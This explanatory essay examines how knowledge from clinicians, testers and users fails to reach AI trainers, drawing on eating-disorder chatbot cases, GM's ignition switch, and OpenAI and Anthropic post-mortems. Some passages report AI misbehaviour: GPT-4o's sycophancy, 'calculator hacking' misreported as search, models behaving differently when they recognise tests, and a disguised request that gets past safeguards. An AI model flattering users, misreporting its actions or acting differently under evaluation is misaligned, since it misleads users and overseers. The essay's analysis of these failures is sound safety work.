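# How deployment knowledge fails to reach model developers in AI labs

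## Who knows how a model behaves in use, and who trains it

Deployment knowledge is what people learn about an AI model's behaviour and effects from settings where someone uses the model or tests it for use. A dietitian whose patient brings in a chatbot's meal plan has some of it, and so does a moderator who has read hundreds of attempts to trick the chatbot. The people who can act on it are the model trainers, the researchers and engineers who choose the data, reward signals and settings that shape a model. They work at AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and much of what they see of a model in use reaches them as scores and samples. Whether the dietitian's observation changes the model depends partly on how training works and partly on how organisations pass information along.

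### How a lab makes a chat model and changes it

In the first stage, pretraining, engineers assemble a very large amount of text, and the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The result, called a base model, has learned grammar, facts and many of the habits of the people who wrote the text. It can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant.

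Post-training teaches a model how to respond to prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew, describes how the lab normally does this. In supervised fine-tuning, trainers give the model a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and it learns to produce similar ones. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

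The scores combine several reward signals. According to OpenAI, these assess whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, and the mix of signals and weights shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that choosing the mix is hard and that each signal "has its quirks".

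A model's faults arise at different stages of training. According to an explainer from the technical publisher O'Reilly, a wrong answer about history probably comes from the pretraining data, though the practical fix may still come later, for instance by teaching the model to search. A condescending tone or a needless refusal is entirely a post-training problem. Clinicians and testers tend to complain about judgement and manner, so most of their corrections would have to be made in post-training. Those corrections would also be combined with other changes. OpenAI reported five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, each combining many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.

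Before release the lab examines the candidate model. OpenAI's review in 2025 had these parts:

- offline evaluations, meaning fixed sets of test questions on things like mathematics, coding and personality;
- spot checks, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels (the company's own name for these is "vibe checks");
- safety evaluations, some of which can block a launch;
- red teaming, for the most capable models and for risky new products, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave;
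- A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. Someone with an eating disorder who asks for a diet plan is not malicious and may well give the answer a thumbs-up.

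Besides training, the instructions and safeguards a lab adds to a model also affect what a user sees. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that a lab can put before every conversation and rewrite without retraining the model. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5.1 model in 2026, the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Safeguards can also differ between products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products with the same underlying model, of which Fable has the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Two people can therefore describe different behaviour from the same model and both be right. If a report doesn't say which product the person was using, a trainer may look for the cause in the wrong place.

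### Who holds deployment knowledge

Domain experts know when a generally correct answer is wrong for a particular person. In *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025), 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates described the risks that generative AI poses to people vulnerable to eating disorders. Brittany Matheson, who teaches at Stanford's medical school, pointed out that a donut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest available choice for someone with anorexia. Experts also recognize terms that others miss. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used questions from an online eating disorder forum, and in a typical one the writer was close to her "UGW", or ultimate goal weight. A model trainer skimming that question could think it was about ordinary dieting.

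Red-teamers know which disguised requests get past a model's safeguards. Winecoff and Klyman give the example of a user who claims to have morning sickness and asks how to hide frequent vomiting from coworkers. Most models would respond cautiously if the user asked directly how to hide purging from their parents.

Policy staff, who decide and write down what a model or its users may do, know what each rule covers and what it excludes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised its Model Spec on August 18, 2026, partly to clarify which relational interactions are appropriate with teenagers. A trainer who has only a score can miss such boundaries. The first AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, had an eating disorders category, but Winecoff and Klyman point out that its definition covered intentional self-harm and explicitly excluded dieting advice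 and negative body image. A model that recommended starvation diets as healthy eating could therefore still pass.

Abuse investigators look for patterns across many messages or accounts. They know, for example, that users respell blocked words. After Instagram restricted searches for certain hashtags, users turned "thigh gap" into "thyghgapp", and the variants grew more elaborate over time. Some of this knowledge is no longer held by any person. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* (August 2026) previewed a system that searches the content of the company's most privacy-sensitive customers for serious abuse, gives no OpenAI employee access to that content, and keeps only narrowly defined signals.

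Support staff see complaints as they arrive, so they can tell when a behaviour began and what the people complaining have in common. Support staff at organisations that build on someone else's technology may also know why a product was designed the way it was. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a chatbot named Tessa. NEDA said Tessa could send only a limited set of prewritten replies, a restriction that served as the safeguard. The technology provider switched Tessa to a generative model without NEDA's knowledge, and it began offering weight-loss advice. NEDA shut it down in 2023 after an outcry on social media.

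Users know what they use a model for. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Users also notice irritations that tests can miss. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 attribute an update of GPT-5.3 Instant to user feedback about tone and conversational flow, problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks".

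User feedback is not enough on its own, though, because people may rate a reply highly even when it has harmed them. In *Private Yet Social* (2024), 26 people with eating disorders tried a chatbot called WellnessBot. They valued having a place to talk without judgement and trusted the bot a good deal, but according to Winecoff and Klyman's summary of the study, it sometimes encouraged impulsive reactions or supported dieting.

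### Why the knowledge does not travel by itself

Deployment knowledge fails to reach developers partly because experts cannot put everything they know into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that skilled people follow rules they are unaware of. Swimmers, for example, stay afloat partly by never fully emptying their lungs, though few could tell you this. This is usually called tacit knowledge, and medical diagnosis is a standard example.

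*"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (Eric von Hippel, 1994) treats tacitness as one of several reasons information is hard to transfer. Von Hippel defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular seeker can use. Stickiness therefore depends partly on the seeker, so the same memo can be easy to use for a trainer who once worked in a hospital and hard for a colleague who didn't. Information is stickier when it is tacit, when the recipient lacks background, or when there is a lot of it and nobody can tell in advance which details matter. Von Hippel quotes a scientist who said that the builder of a gravitational-wave detector, explaining it to someone who wants to copy it, might forget to mention that the technician always weighs down the glued parts with a copy of *Physical Review*, and that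 this could make all the difference.

Von Hippel cites David Teece's study of 26 international technology transfers, in which passing on the know-how accounted for between 2 and 59 per cent of the project's total cost, 19 per cent on average. In 27 breakdowns of circuit-board assembly machines that von Hippel studied with Marcie Tyre, engineers drove two or three hours between the development lab and the factory, about twice per problem and in some cases seven times. They could not know which facts they needed until they had stood in the plant and tried things, though none of those facts was hard to bring back. A trainer who asks a clinician to "send over the relevant information" is in the same position as an engineer who stays in the lab.

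AI teams had this problem before chatbots. *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier interviews in which subject experts and data scientists "speak a different language", and data scientists sometimes could not turn an expert's problem into one their methods could address. The paper's own study covered only four people at IBM, all on the developers' side.

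Motives, such as trainers not caring or the policy team guarding its turf, may not explain all of this. Szulanski (1996) tested that kind of explanation in ordinary companies. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* examined 122 attempts to copy a superior practice from one unit of a firm to another, covering 38 practices in eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. For each transfer, Szulanski sent questionnaires to the source unit, the receiving unit and a third party, and he got 271 back. The questionnaires measured nine possible barriers and five kinds of difficulty, from problems before the decision to transfer to problems making the practice routine.

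His method, canonical correlation, finds the weighted sum of the barriers that correlates most strongly with a weighted sum of the difficulties. The size of a barrier's weight indicates how much that barrier contributes.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity (the background needed to value and use the knowledge) | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity (nobody is sure why the practice works) | 0.34 |
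| Arduous relationship (distant, laborious contact between the units) | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |

The two weighted sums correlated at 0.87. Missing answers cut the main analysis to 87 questionnaires, but the same three barriers ranked highest when Szulanski reran it with 142.

Szulanski's findings are only suggestive for AI labs. The data are correlational, and the units studied were peers copying a practice that already worked, whereas a clinician who passes knowledge to trainers isn't asking them to copy the clinic's work. A more serious limit, which Szulanski acknowledges, is that the sample missed most abandoned transfers. Where nobody wanted the knowledge, there was probably no transfer to survey, so the study may understate the role of motive. It does support the narrower claim that goodwill and incentives are not the main things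 missing among people who have already agreed to pass something on.

### The clinician and the calorie question

In an invented case, a clinician who treats eating disorders spends an afternoon chatting with a lab's model, writing the way her patients write. Early on, she mentions that her throat is always sore after dinner and that she runs the bathroom tap so her flatmates won't hear. The model responds sympathetically and suggests seeing a doctor if the soreness lasts. She chats with it about a film for a while, then asks how many calories are in a bowl of pasta with cream sauce. The model gives an accurate range and adds a friendly remark about portion size.

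A trainer who samples that last exchange finds nothing wrong with it, but the clinician does, because the tap and the throat are hints of purging, which means vomiting or taking laxatives to undo a meal. After those hints, a calorie figure becomes an amount to get rid of. The clinician would not have refused to answer, either. Savannah Erwin, another of Winecoff and Klyman's experts, explained that clinicians avoid arguing with the disorder on its own terms and turn to the worry behind the question. The clinician also doesn't want the model to treat every question about pasta as a symptom. Wang and colleagues warn that indiscriminate refusal can pathologise ordinary concerns and withhold useful guidance. The right answer depends on what came earlier in the conversation, and the clinician recognises the details that matter when she sees them but could not write out a full list.

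Models do have this general kind of trouble. Wang and colleagues gave three open-weight models from 2026 a set of 97 forum questions, first alone and then with short user biographies. High-risk replies were about twice as common without the biographies, when the only clues were in the wording of the questions. An explicit sign of an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points. These results are consistent with a model that responds to disclosures but misses hints. However, each test used a single message, and another AI model graded the replies.

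In *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), a specialist clinician rated 268 model replies. She judged up to about 30 per cent unsafe when the request was neutral and 68.2 per cent unsafe in risky contexts. The models were small ones from 2024, well behind what the big labs now offer. The labs are also aware of the subject, and by mid-2026 Anthropic was reporting on a separate disordered-eating evaluation. The invented clinician's point is more specific than the general topic of such a test, and it still has to reach the people who decide how models are trained.

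### Six steps, and two ways of failing

For her observation to change the model, six things have to happen.

1. Someone notices. The clinician has to hold a long enough conversation and recognise a polite, accurate reply as a fault.
2. She reports it to a person whose job includes hearing it, with the whole conversation attached and the product named.
3. Someone puts it in usable form, such as a set of example answers or a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer).
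4. Trainers train it in, through fine-tuning examples or a reward signal.
5. Someone checks the result, using conversations with the hints and conversations without them, because a model that now refuses every calorie question has gone wrong in a new way.
6. Whoever approves the release weighs any remaining fault against everything else in the update.

If the observation gets lost at any of these points, the model still gives the number. The user sees the same result whether the knowledge never arrived or it arrived and somebody in the lab overruled it.

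A workable test is whether anyone with the authority to change or hold back the model could have stated the clinician's point, in words she would accept, before the decision. A ticket in a queue is not enough, nor is a summary such as "tester dislikes calorie answers", which leaves out the earlier hints. If nobody could have stated the point, the lab needs better ways to collect and record reports, or people who understand both eating disorders and training. If someone could have, more reporting will only produce more warnings to set aside, and the lab needs to examine who decides, on what grounds, and whether they have to record the reason. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 was at least partly a failure of this second kind, since some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off and the company released it anyway.

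Developers can be right to overrule people who know how a model behaves in use. The clinician, for example, sees the people whom calorie figures harm but few of those they help, and someone has to consider both. An outsider can't always tell whether developers overruled this kind of knowledge or never received it. The engineers behind Tessa may not have known why NEDA wanted scripted replies, or they may have known and thought a generative model was worth the risk.

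The two can also be hard to tell apart inside the training run. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lab adds up two reward signals, helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and clinical safety with a weight of 0.3. The bare calorie figure scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a weighted total of 0.69. The reply the clinician would have given scores 0.4 and 1.0, for a total of 0.58. Training will favour the bare figure, even though the reward includes her criterion and both safety scores are exactly what she would give. Her reply would score higher only if the safety weight were above roughly 0.38, with the two weights still summing to 1. Whoever chose 0.3 has in effect overruled her, possibly without having heard of the case.

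## Collecting what users, testers and staff have noticed

The clinician's conversation about pasta is a single report. Before a lab treats it as a fault in the model, somebody has to connect it with other reports of the same thing, which may be with the support team, in a red-teamer's notes or on a forum that nobody at the lab reads. Sociologists and accident investigators have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly by working out after a disaster who had known what.

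### Turner's study of disasters

The sociologist Barry Turner first studied three disasters in the British Isles: the coal tip that slid onto a school at Aberfan in 1966, the collision at Hixon level crossing in 1968, and the fire at the Summerland leisure centre in 1973. Public inquiries had already gathered the letters, minutes and testimony. Turner compared the inquiries, classified what people had believed and done in the years before each disaster, and looked for features the cases shared. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he extended the method to British accidents over an 11-year period.

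Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, listed rigid beliefs within institutions among the common features of disasters, along with neglect of complaints from outsiders and "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the real danger. At Hixon, a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer was slowly crossing the railway when an express train hit it and killed 11 people. Railway staff knew that the automatic barriers gave 24 seconds' warning, and the haulage company knew how slowly its vehicle moved. The crew was worrying about the overhead electric wires, and nobody in the convoy used the telephone provided at the crossing for drivers of slow loads.

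Turner used the term "incubation period" for the years in which such facts accumulate, unnoticed or misunderstood. He later revised the book with Nick Pidgeon, and the teaching slides *A incubação dos desastres* summarise their view that knowledge about risks and precautions is unevenly distributed in society. The slides also suggest asking who was surprised by any given disaster, which is useful because some people usually weren't.

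Turner studied only cases that ended badly, and he read them knowing how they ended. Organisations hold scattered, worrying facts all the time, and most of those facts probably come to nothing. A lab therefore can't use his work to estimate how often a handful of odd complaints is the start of something serious. The work is more useful as a guide to where the missing information tends to be.

### The General Motors ignition switch

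For about a decade, General Motors failed to connect two faults in the same car. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt turned so easily that a knee brushing the key fob could move it from Run to Accessory while the car was being driven. That stalled the engine and cut the power steering and power brakes, and it also stopped the airbags from deploying. By the time of the 2014 recall, GM attributed at least 13 deaths to the switch. The company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long, and his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses.

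Engineers knew about the stalls almost from the start. According to the *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), given to a Senate subcommittee, the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail with the ignition in Accessory. They reasoned that a driver could still maneuver a stalled car to the side of the road, so they classed the problem as one of "customer satisfaction". Committees therefore weighed the price of each possible fix and rejected the fixes as too expensive, although cost would not have mattered for a safety defect.

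GM settled for a bulletin asking dealers to warn customers about heavy key chains. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), the company kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin because it was a "hot" word that could suggest a safety issue. Anyone who later searched GM's documents for stalls would presumably have missed the bulletin.

Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, made the connection from outside GM while investigating a 2006 crash that had killed two teenage girls. The airbags had not deployed. In his report of 14 February 2007, which NBC News' *'On Deaf Ears'* describes, Young noted from the car's "black box" that the ignition had been in Accessory before the impact, and he confirmed this from the key's position. He then searched for similar cases and found GM's own bulletin and five complaints to federal regulators about Cobalts stalling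 on the road, three of them from drivers whose legs had touched the ignition or key chain. A team from Indiana University reached the same conclusion that year.

An electronic copy of Young's report was in GM's files in 2007. No engineer investigating the switch reported seeing it until 2014.

The crash also reached GM by another route. In a letter criticising the Valukas report, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) pointed out that GM had included the crash in an early-warning summary for the federal regulator in January 2007, and that the regulator had sent GM's head of product investigations an inquiry about the deaths that May. The regulator had complaints, early-warning data and special crash investigations. According to testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the regulator examined this material several times without finding enough evidence of a defect to open a formal investigation.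 It maintained that GM had critical information that would have helped. Gathering the reports was not enough, because someone also had to know how a stall could disable an airbag.

In 2006 the GM engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stiffer version but kept the same part number. GM's investigators could see that the accident data changed markedly around the 2008 model year, but their records showed the same switch throughout. They learned in 2013 that the switch had changed, when an expert for a plaintiff's lawyer took switches apart and compared them. Thompson (2014) reported that a GM investigator also missed fatality reports that might have exposed the same fault in another car, the Saturn Ion.

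Young had far less data than GM, but he was trying to explain one wrecked car and used whatever information was relevant to it. GM's staff treated stalling and airbags as separate categories.

Ignorance doesn't explain the whole delay, though. By 2011 GM staff knew there was a pattern of airbag failures and that the switch might be to blame, and outside lawyers had warned the company about punitive damages, but the investigation still languished. From that point, GM seems to have set the warning aside. Valukas found that senior executives did not know about the switch until December 2013, though at least one victim's mother still questioned this after reading about his findings.

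### Early signs of dependence and distress at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy staff were worrying about emotional dependence on chatbots two years before ChatGPT existed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes their concern, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In 2020, Replika was using OpenAI's language model, and its app let people create AI companions. Many users fell in love with them. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

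Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees also argued in memos and on Slack about OpenAI's arrangement with Replika. Some called it risky, while others said adults should be able to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

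That settled what to do about one customer and one kind of content. It is less clear what happened to Krueger's broader finding that vulnerable people were trusting a system nobody had trained to help them. She later said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

In 2024, OpenAI gave outside red-teamers early access to a new voice mode, and some told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 recruits who used it daily for a month. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. OpenAI learned from this which users to look at, though not whether heavy use had harmed them, since lonely or unwell people may use a chatbot more.

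In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them better than any human had and was explaining cosmic secrets to them. Altman forwarded the emails to several senior colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this was how the company became aware of the behaviour.

OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so although the company had emails from people who happened to write to the chief executive, it could not tell how common such conversations were.

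Reading conversations at random would have been a slow way to find users with signs of psychosis or mania. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a statistical sample and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of either, or 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. A reviewer who looked at 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about an even chance of finding no one with these signs, because 0.9993 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.5. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would need to look at about 4,300 users, and would also have to recognise a cheerful conversation about hidden mathematics as a symptom. The 0.07 per cent estimate is for a model that OpenAI had already made less validating, so the rate in the spring of 2025 may have been different.

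Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI connected the evidence only after the MIT study, the users' accounts and the withdrawal of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. As with Turner, some caution is needed here, because policy researchers raise many concerns and there is no public list of the ones from 2020 that turned out not to matter. Even so, Krueger's tests were concrete, and somebody could have rerun them on every later model.

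### Two rounds of complaints at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of user complaints that its staff could not at first confirm. The 2025 problems came from the servers and software that run the Claude models, and the 2026 problems came from product settings and code, mainly in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Neither was a training fault, but the first stage is the same for any kind of fault. Users notice something wrong, and someone inside the company has to work out whether their complaints share a cause.

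The first account is Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), with some dates from the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The second is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

| Fault | In effect | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 | Wrong servers handled 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
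| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug | 26 August to 5 September 2025 (Haiku 3.5) | 10 | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 | Slightly weaker results in internal tests; users found Claude Code less intelligent |
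| Lost reasoning history | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 | Forgetfulness and repetition in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The routing error peaked during one hour on 31 August 2025, two days after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same place, so some people had persistent trouble with a model that worked well for their colleagues. The other two bugs were active at the same time, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the post-mortem's statement that the reports "didn't point to any single cause".

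#### Why tests and staff use missed the faults

Evaluations missed the 2025 bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Averages also hide faults that affect few requests. A hypothetical fault that lowers scores by 20 points on 0.8 per cent of requests would lower the overall average by 0.16 points, which most people would take for noise. Evaluations also have to run on the system that users reach. Anthropic's remedies included making evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on its production servers.

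In 2026 many staff used an internal version of Claude Code for testing new features, which was slightly different from the product customers had. The bug that discarded Claude's reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. An unrelated change to the display also suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried an external build. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had already failed to catch it. Finding the cause took more than a week.

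Several weeks of internal testing found no regressions from the instruction to be brief. Anthropic found the 3 per cent drop only later, when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time.

Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude's default reasoning effort from high to medium after some users complained that it thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Other users then complained that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most people stayed on medium, and the company eventually reversed the decision. Users can notice and describe a slow screen more easily than slightly worse reasoning, so counting complaints will overrepresent problems like slowness.

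#### What engineers were not allowed to see

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a blog post on the first post-mortem, highlighted the role of privacy rules. Anthropic limits how and when engineers can look at conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules protect people who tell Claude about their health or their employer's code, but they also kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

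Anthropic also had no clear way to match complaints to its own changes. Negative reports jumped on 29 August 2025, the day of the traffic change, but nobody immediately connected the two. GM's investigators had the same trouble with the switch that changed while its part number stayed the same. Complaints are much easier to interpret alongside a complete, dated list of changes, including those that seemed too routine to matter. One commenter in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) wanted Anthropic to at least tell users whenever it altered the system prompt.

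During the 2026 episode, Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, assembled a better record than most complainants could. She published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's post-mortem doesn't confirm every claim she made, but InfoQ judged that the symptoms she reported closely matched the three causes. She had the advantage of complete sessions over a long period, and no privacy rule stopped her from reading them.

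Anthropic was slow to accept such users' reports. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that the company's early communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic disputed suggestions that it had not been transparent. It said it had started investigating in early March but had found it hard to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. It eventually credited the users who had sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

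A training fault would be easier to reproduce than these in one respect, because everyone on the same model version gets the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An engineer with the full conversation can replay it many times and see how often the bad reply comes back. But the fault may have no useful start date. Complaints won't spike if every recent model has answered the calorie question the same way.

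### Ways of collecting, and what each costs

Thumbs ratings are the easiest feedback to collect, because each one takes the user one click. They come in large numbers, and a lab can sort them by date and product, so they are useful for spotting a sudden change. They are less useful for explaining the change, because a thumbs-down doesn't include a reason. Ratings also favour whatever pleases people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI traced the flattery in its April 2025 update to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

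Free-text reports can include the reason, and sometimes the whole conversation. Anthropic eventually used them to solve both cases. But users have to notice the fault and bother to describe it, so the reports over-represent confident, technical people who are paying for the product. Somebody at the lab then has to read the reports and avoid filing them too early. A complaint that a model "gave calories after I mentioned my throat" could go under nutrition, medical advice or tone, and who sees it depends on the heading. Keeping the original words alongside the heading takes almost no effort. GM's experience suggests it is also worth letting someone change the heading later.

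Searching conversations for named harms finds problems among people who never complain. It also produces counts, as OpenAI's later work on psychosis and attachment did. But it finds only what somebody has already thought to look for, which left OpenAI short of information in March 2025. With each new category, software and perhaps staff also examine more private conversation. Many people would accept this loss of privacy when OpenAI searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, as it now does, but they might object to a search for signs of loneliness.

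#### Summaries that protect privacy

Anthropic's answer to the privacy problem is a system named Clio, which lets staff see patterns of use without reading individual chats. *Clio* (2024) presents it as a combination of AI-written summaries, removal of personal details and strict minimum group sizes. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, sets out the stages:

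1. A model reads each chat and writes a short description of some aspect of it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions.
3. The system discards groups with too few chats or users, for example fewer than 50 chats.
4. A model writes a summary of each group.
5. Another model call grades the summary for privacy, from 1 (it contains things like names or locations) to 5 (general details only).

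Clio can find uses that nobody had thought to search for, unlike a list of named harms. But the minimum group size that protects users also hides rare problems. In a sample of a million conversations, a threshold of 50 hides anything less common than 1 in 20,000, even if the software puts every instance in the same group.

Clio may well miss the problem in the clinician's conversation. *CLIOPATRA* concentrates on descriptions of the user's request. Here the user asked for the calories in a bowl of pasta, so Clio would probably group the conversation with thousands of ordinary questions about food. The running tap and the sore throat would be lost at the first stage. To keep them, someone would need a reason to think of asking for a different description, perhaps "signs earlier in the chat that should have changed the answer".

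Removing names does not make a summary safe either, and *CLIOPATRA* is about leakage from these summaries. A rare combination of symptoms can identify a person to someone who knows them, but experts often need such rare combinations of details.

#### Looking for conversations that went badly

OpenAI has tried to find faults in ChatGPT without deciding in advance which ones to look for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped the results by theme. The study used only conversations from users whose settings allowed it.

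Conversations in which the mood deteriorated were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. Some of the faults would have been hard to specify in advance. When one user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, ChatGPT supplied code that removed entire rows and didn't suggest a backup. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive turns with the same offer to continue, which looks harmless in any single reply. The method also recovered known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from the text alone. More capable models worked better as judges.

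This would have caught some of the complaints about Claude Code, where users showed their annoyance. It seems much less suited to the emails of March 2025, whose senders were delighted. Someone who wants a calorie figure in order to purge may also be satisfied when they get it. Sheahan did find some faults that users apparently hadn't noticed, but the search still began with a person who sounded worse at the end than at the start.

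#### Tests built from real traffic

A lab can also replay real conversations with a model it has not yet released. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated auditors look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and other models count the familiar kinds. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers repeat the counts on real traffic to see how well the earlier counts predicted them.

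OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested a replay method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with 20 categories of misbehaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would typically correspond to a true rate between about 7 and 15. The paper also compared the method with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay method correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12, and the older tests did so in 7.

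The model also rarely recognises replayed conversations as tests, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and genuine use, it labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of real traffic, 5.1 per cent of replayed traffic and at least 98.9 per cent of conventional evaluations.

The forecasts are sometimes poor. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as before, except where rates had changed substantially. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this to differences between the replay system and the live one. Anthropic had much the same problem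 with its internal builds.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, people who had not allowed their data to be used, and Temporary Chats. Someone hiding an eating disorder might well use a Temporary Chat, so the excluded conversations may include many of those a clinician would most want to see.

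Researchers outside a lab have even less information because they can't see its traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) consider whether these researchers can use public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough for rough comparisons between models.

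Replay would suit the clinician's case better than a summary because it keeps the earlier messages, so the new model would still have the ones about the tap and the sore throat when it answered. But the models doing the counting would need a category for her complaint, and "gives a correct calorie figure" is not an obvious entry in a list that includes sexual content and deceiving the user.

Her own transcript could be the starting point, as one wrecked Cobalt was for Young. A lab could have a model search permitted traffic for conversations like hers, in which a user hints at purging early on and asks for numbers later. She could then review a few dozen candidates, with identifying details removed, and mark the ones that worry her. If most turned out to be harmless, either the pattern is rarer than she feared or the search missed what she meant, and the lab would need her help to tell which.

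## Passing warnings between organisations

When a clinician reports the calorie answer to one lab, the warning reaches only that lab. Another company's model may give the same figure after the same hints, and a hospital that builds a service on either model may never hear of the problem. Much deployment knowledge starts with a customer, an outside tester or a competitor, who may have little reason to pass it on. American airlines and nuclear plants had this difficulty in the 1970s, and each industry set up a permanent system for sharing warnings only after an accident that people in other organisations had foreseen.

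### TWA Flight 514

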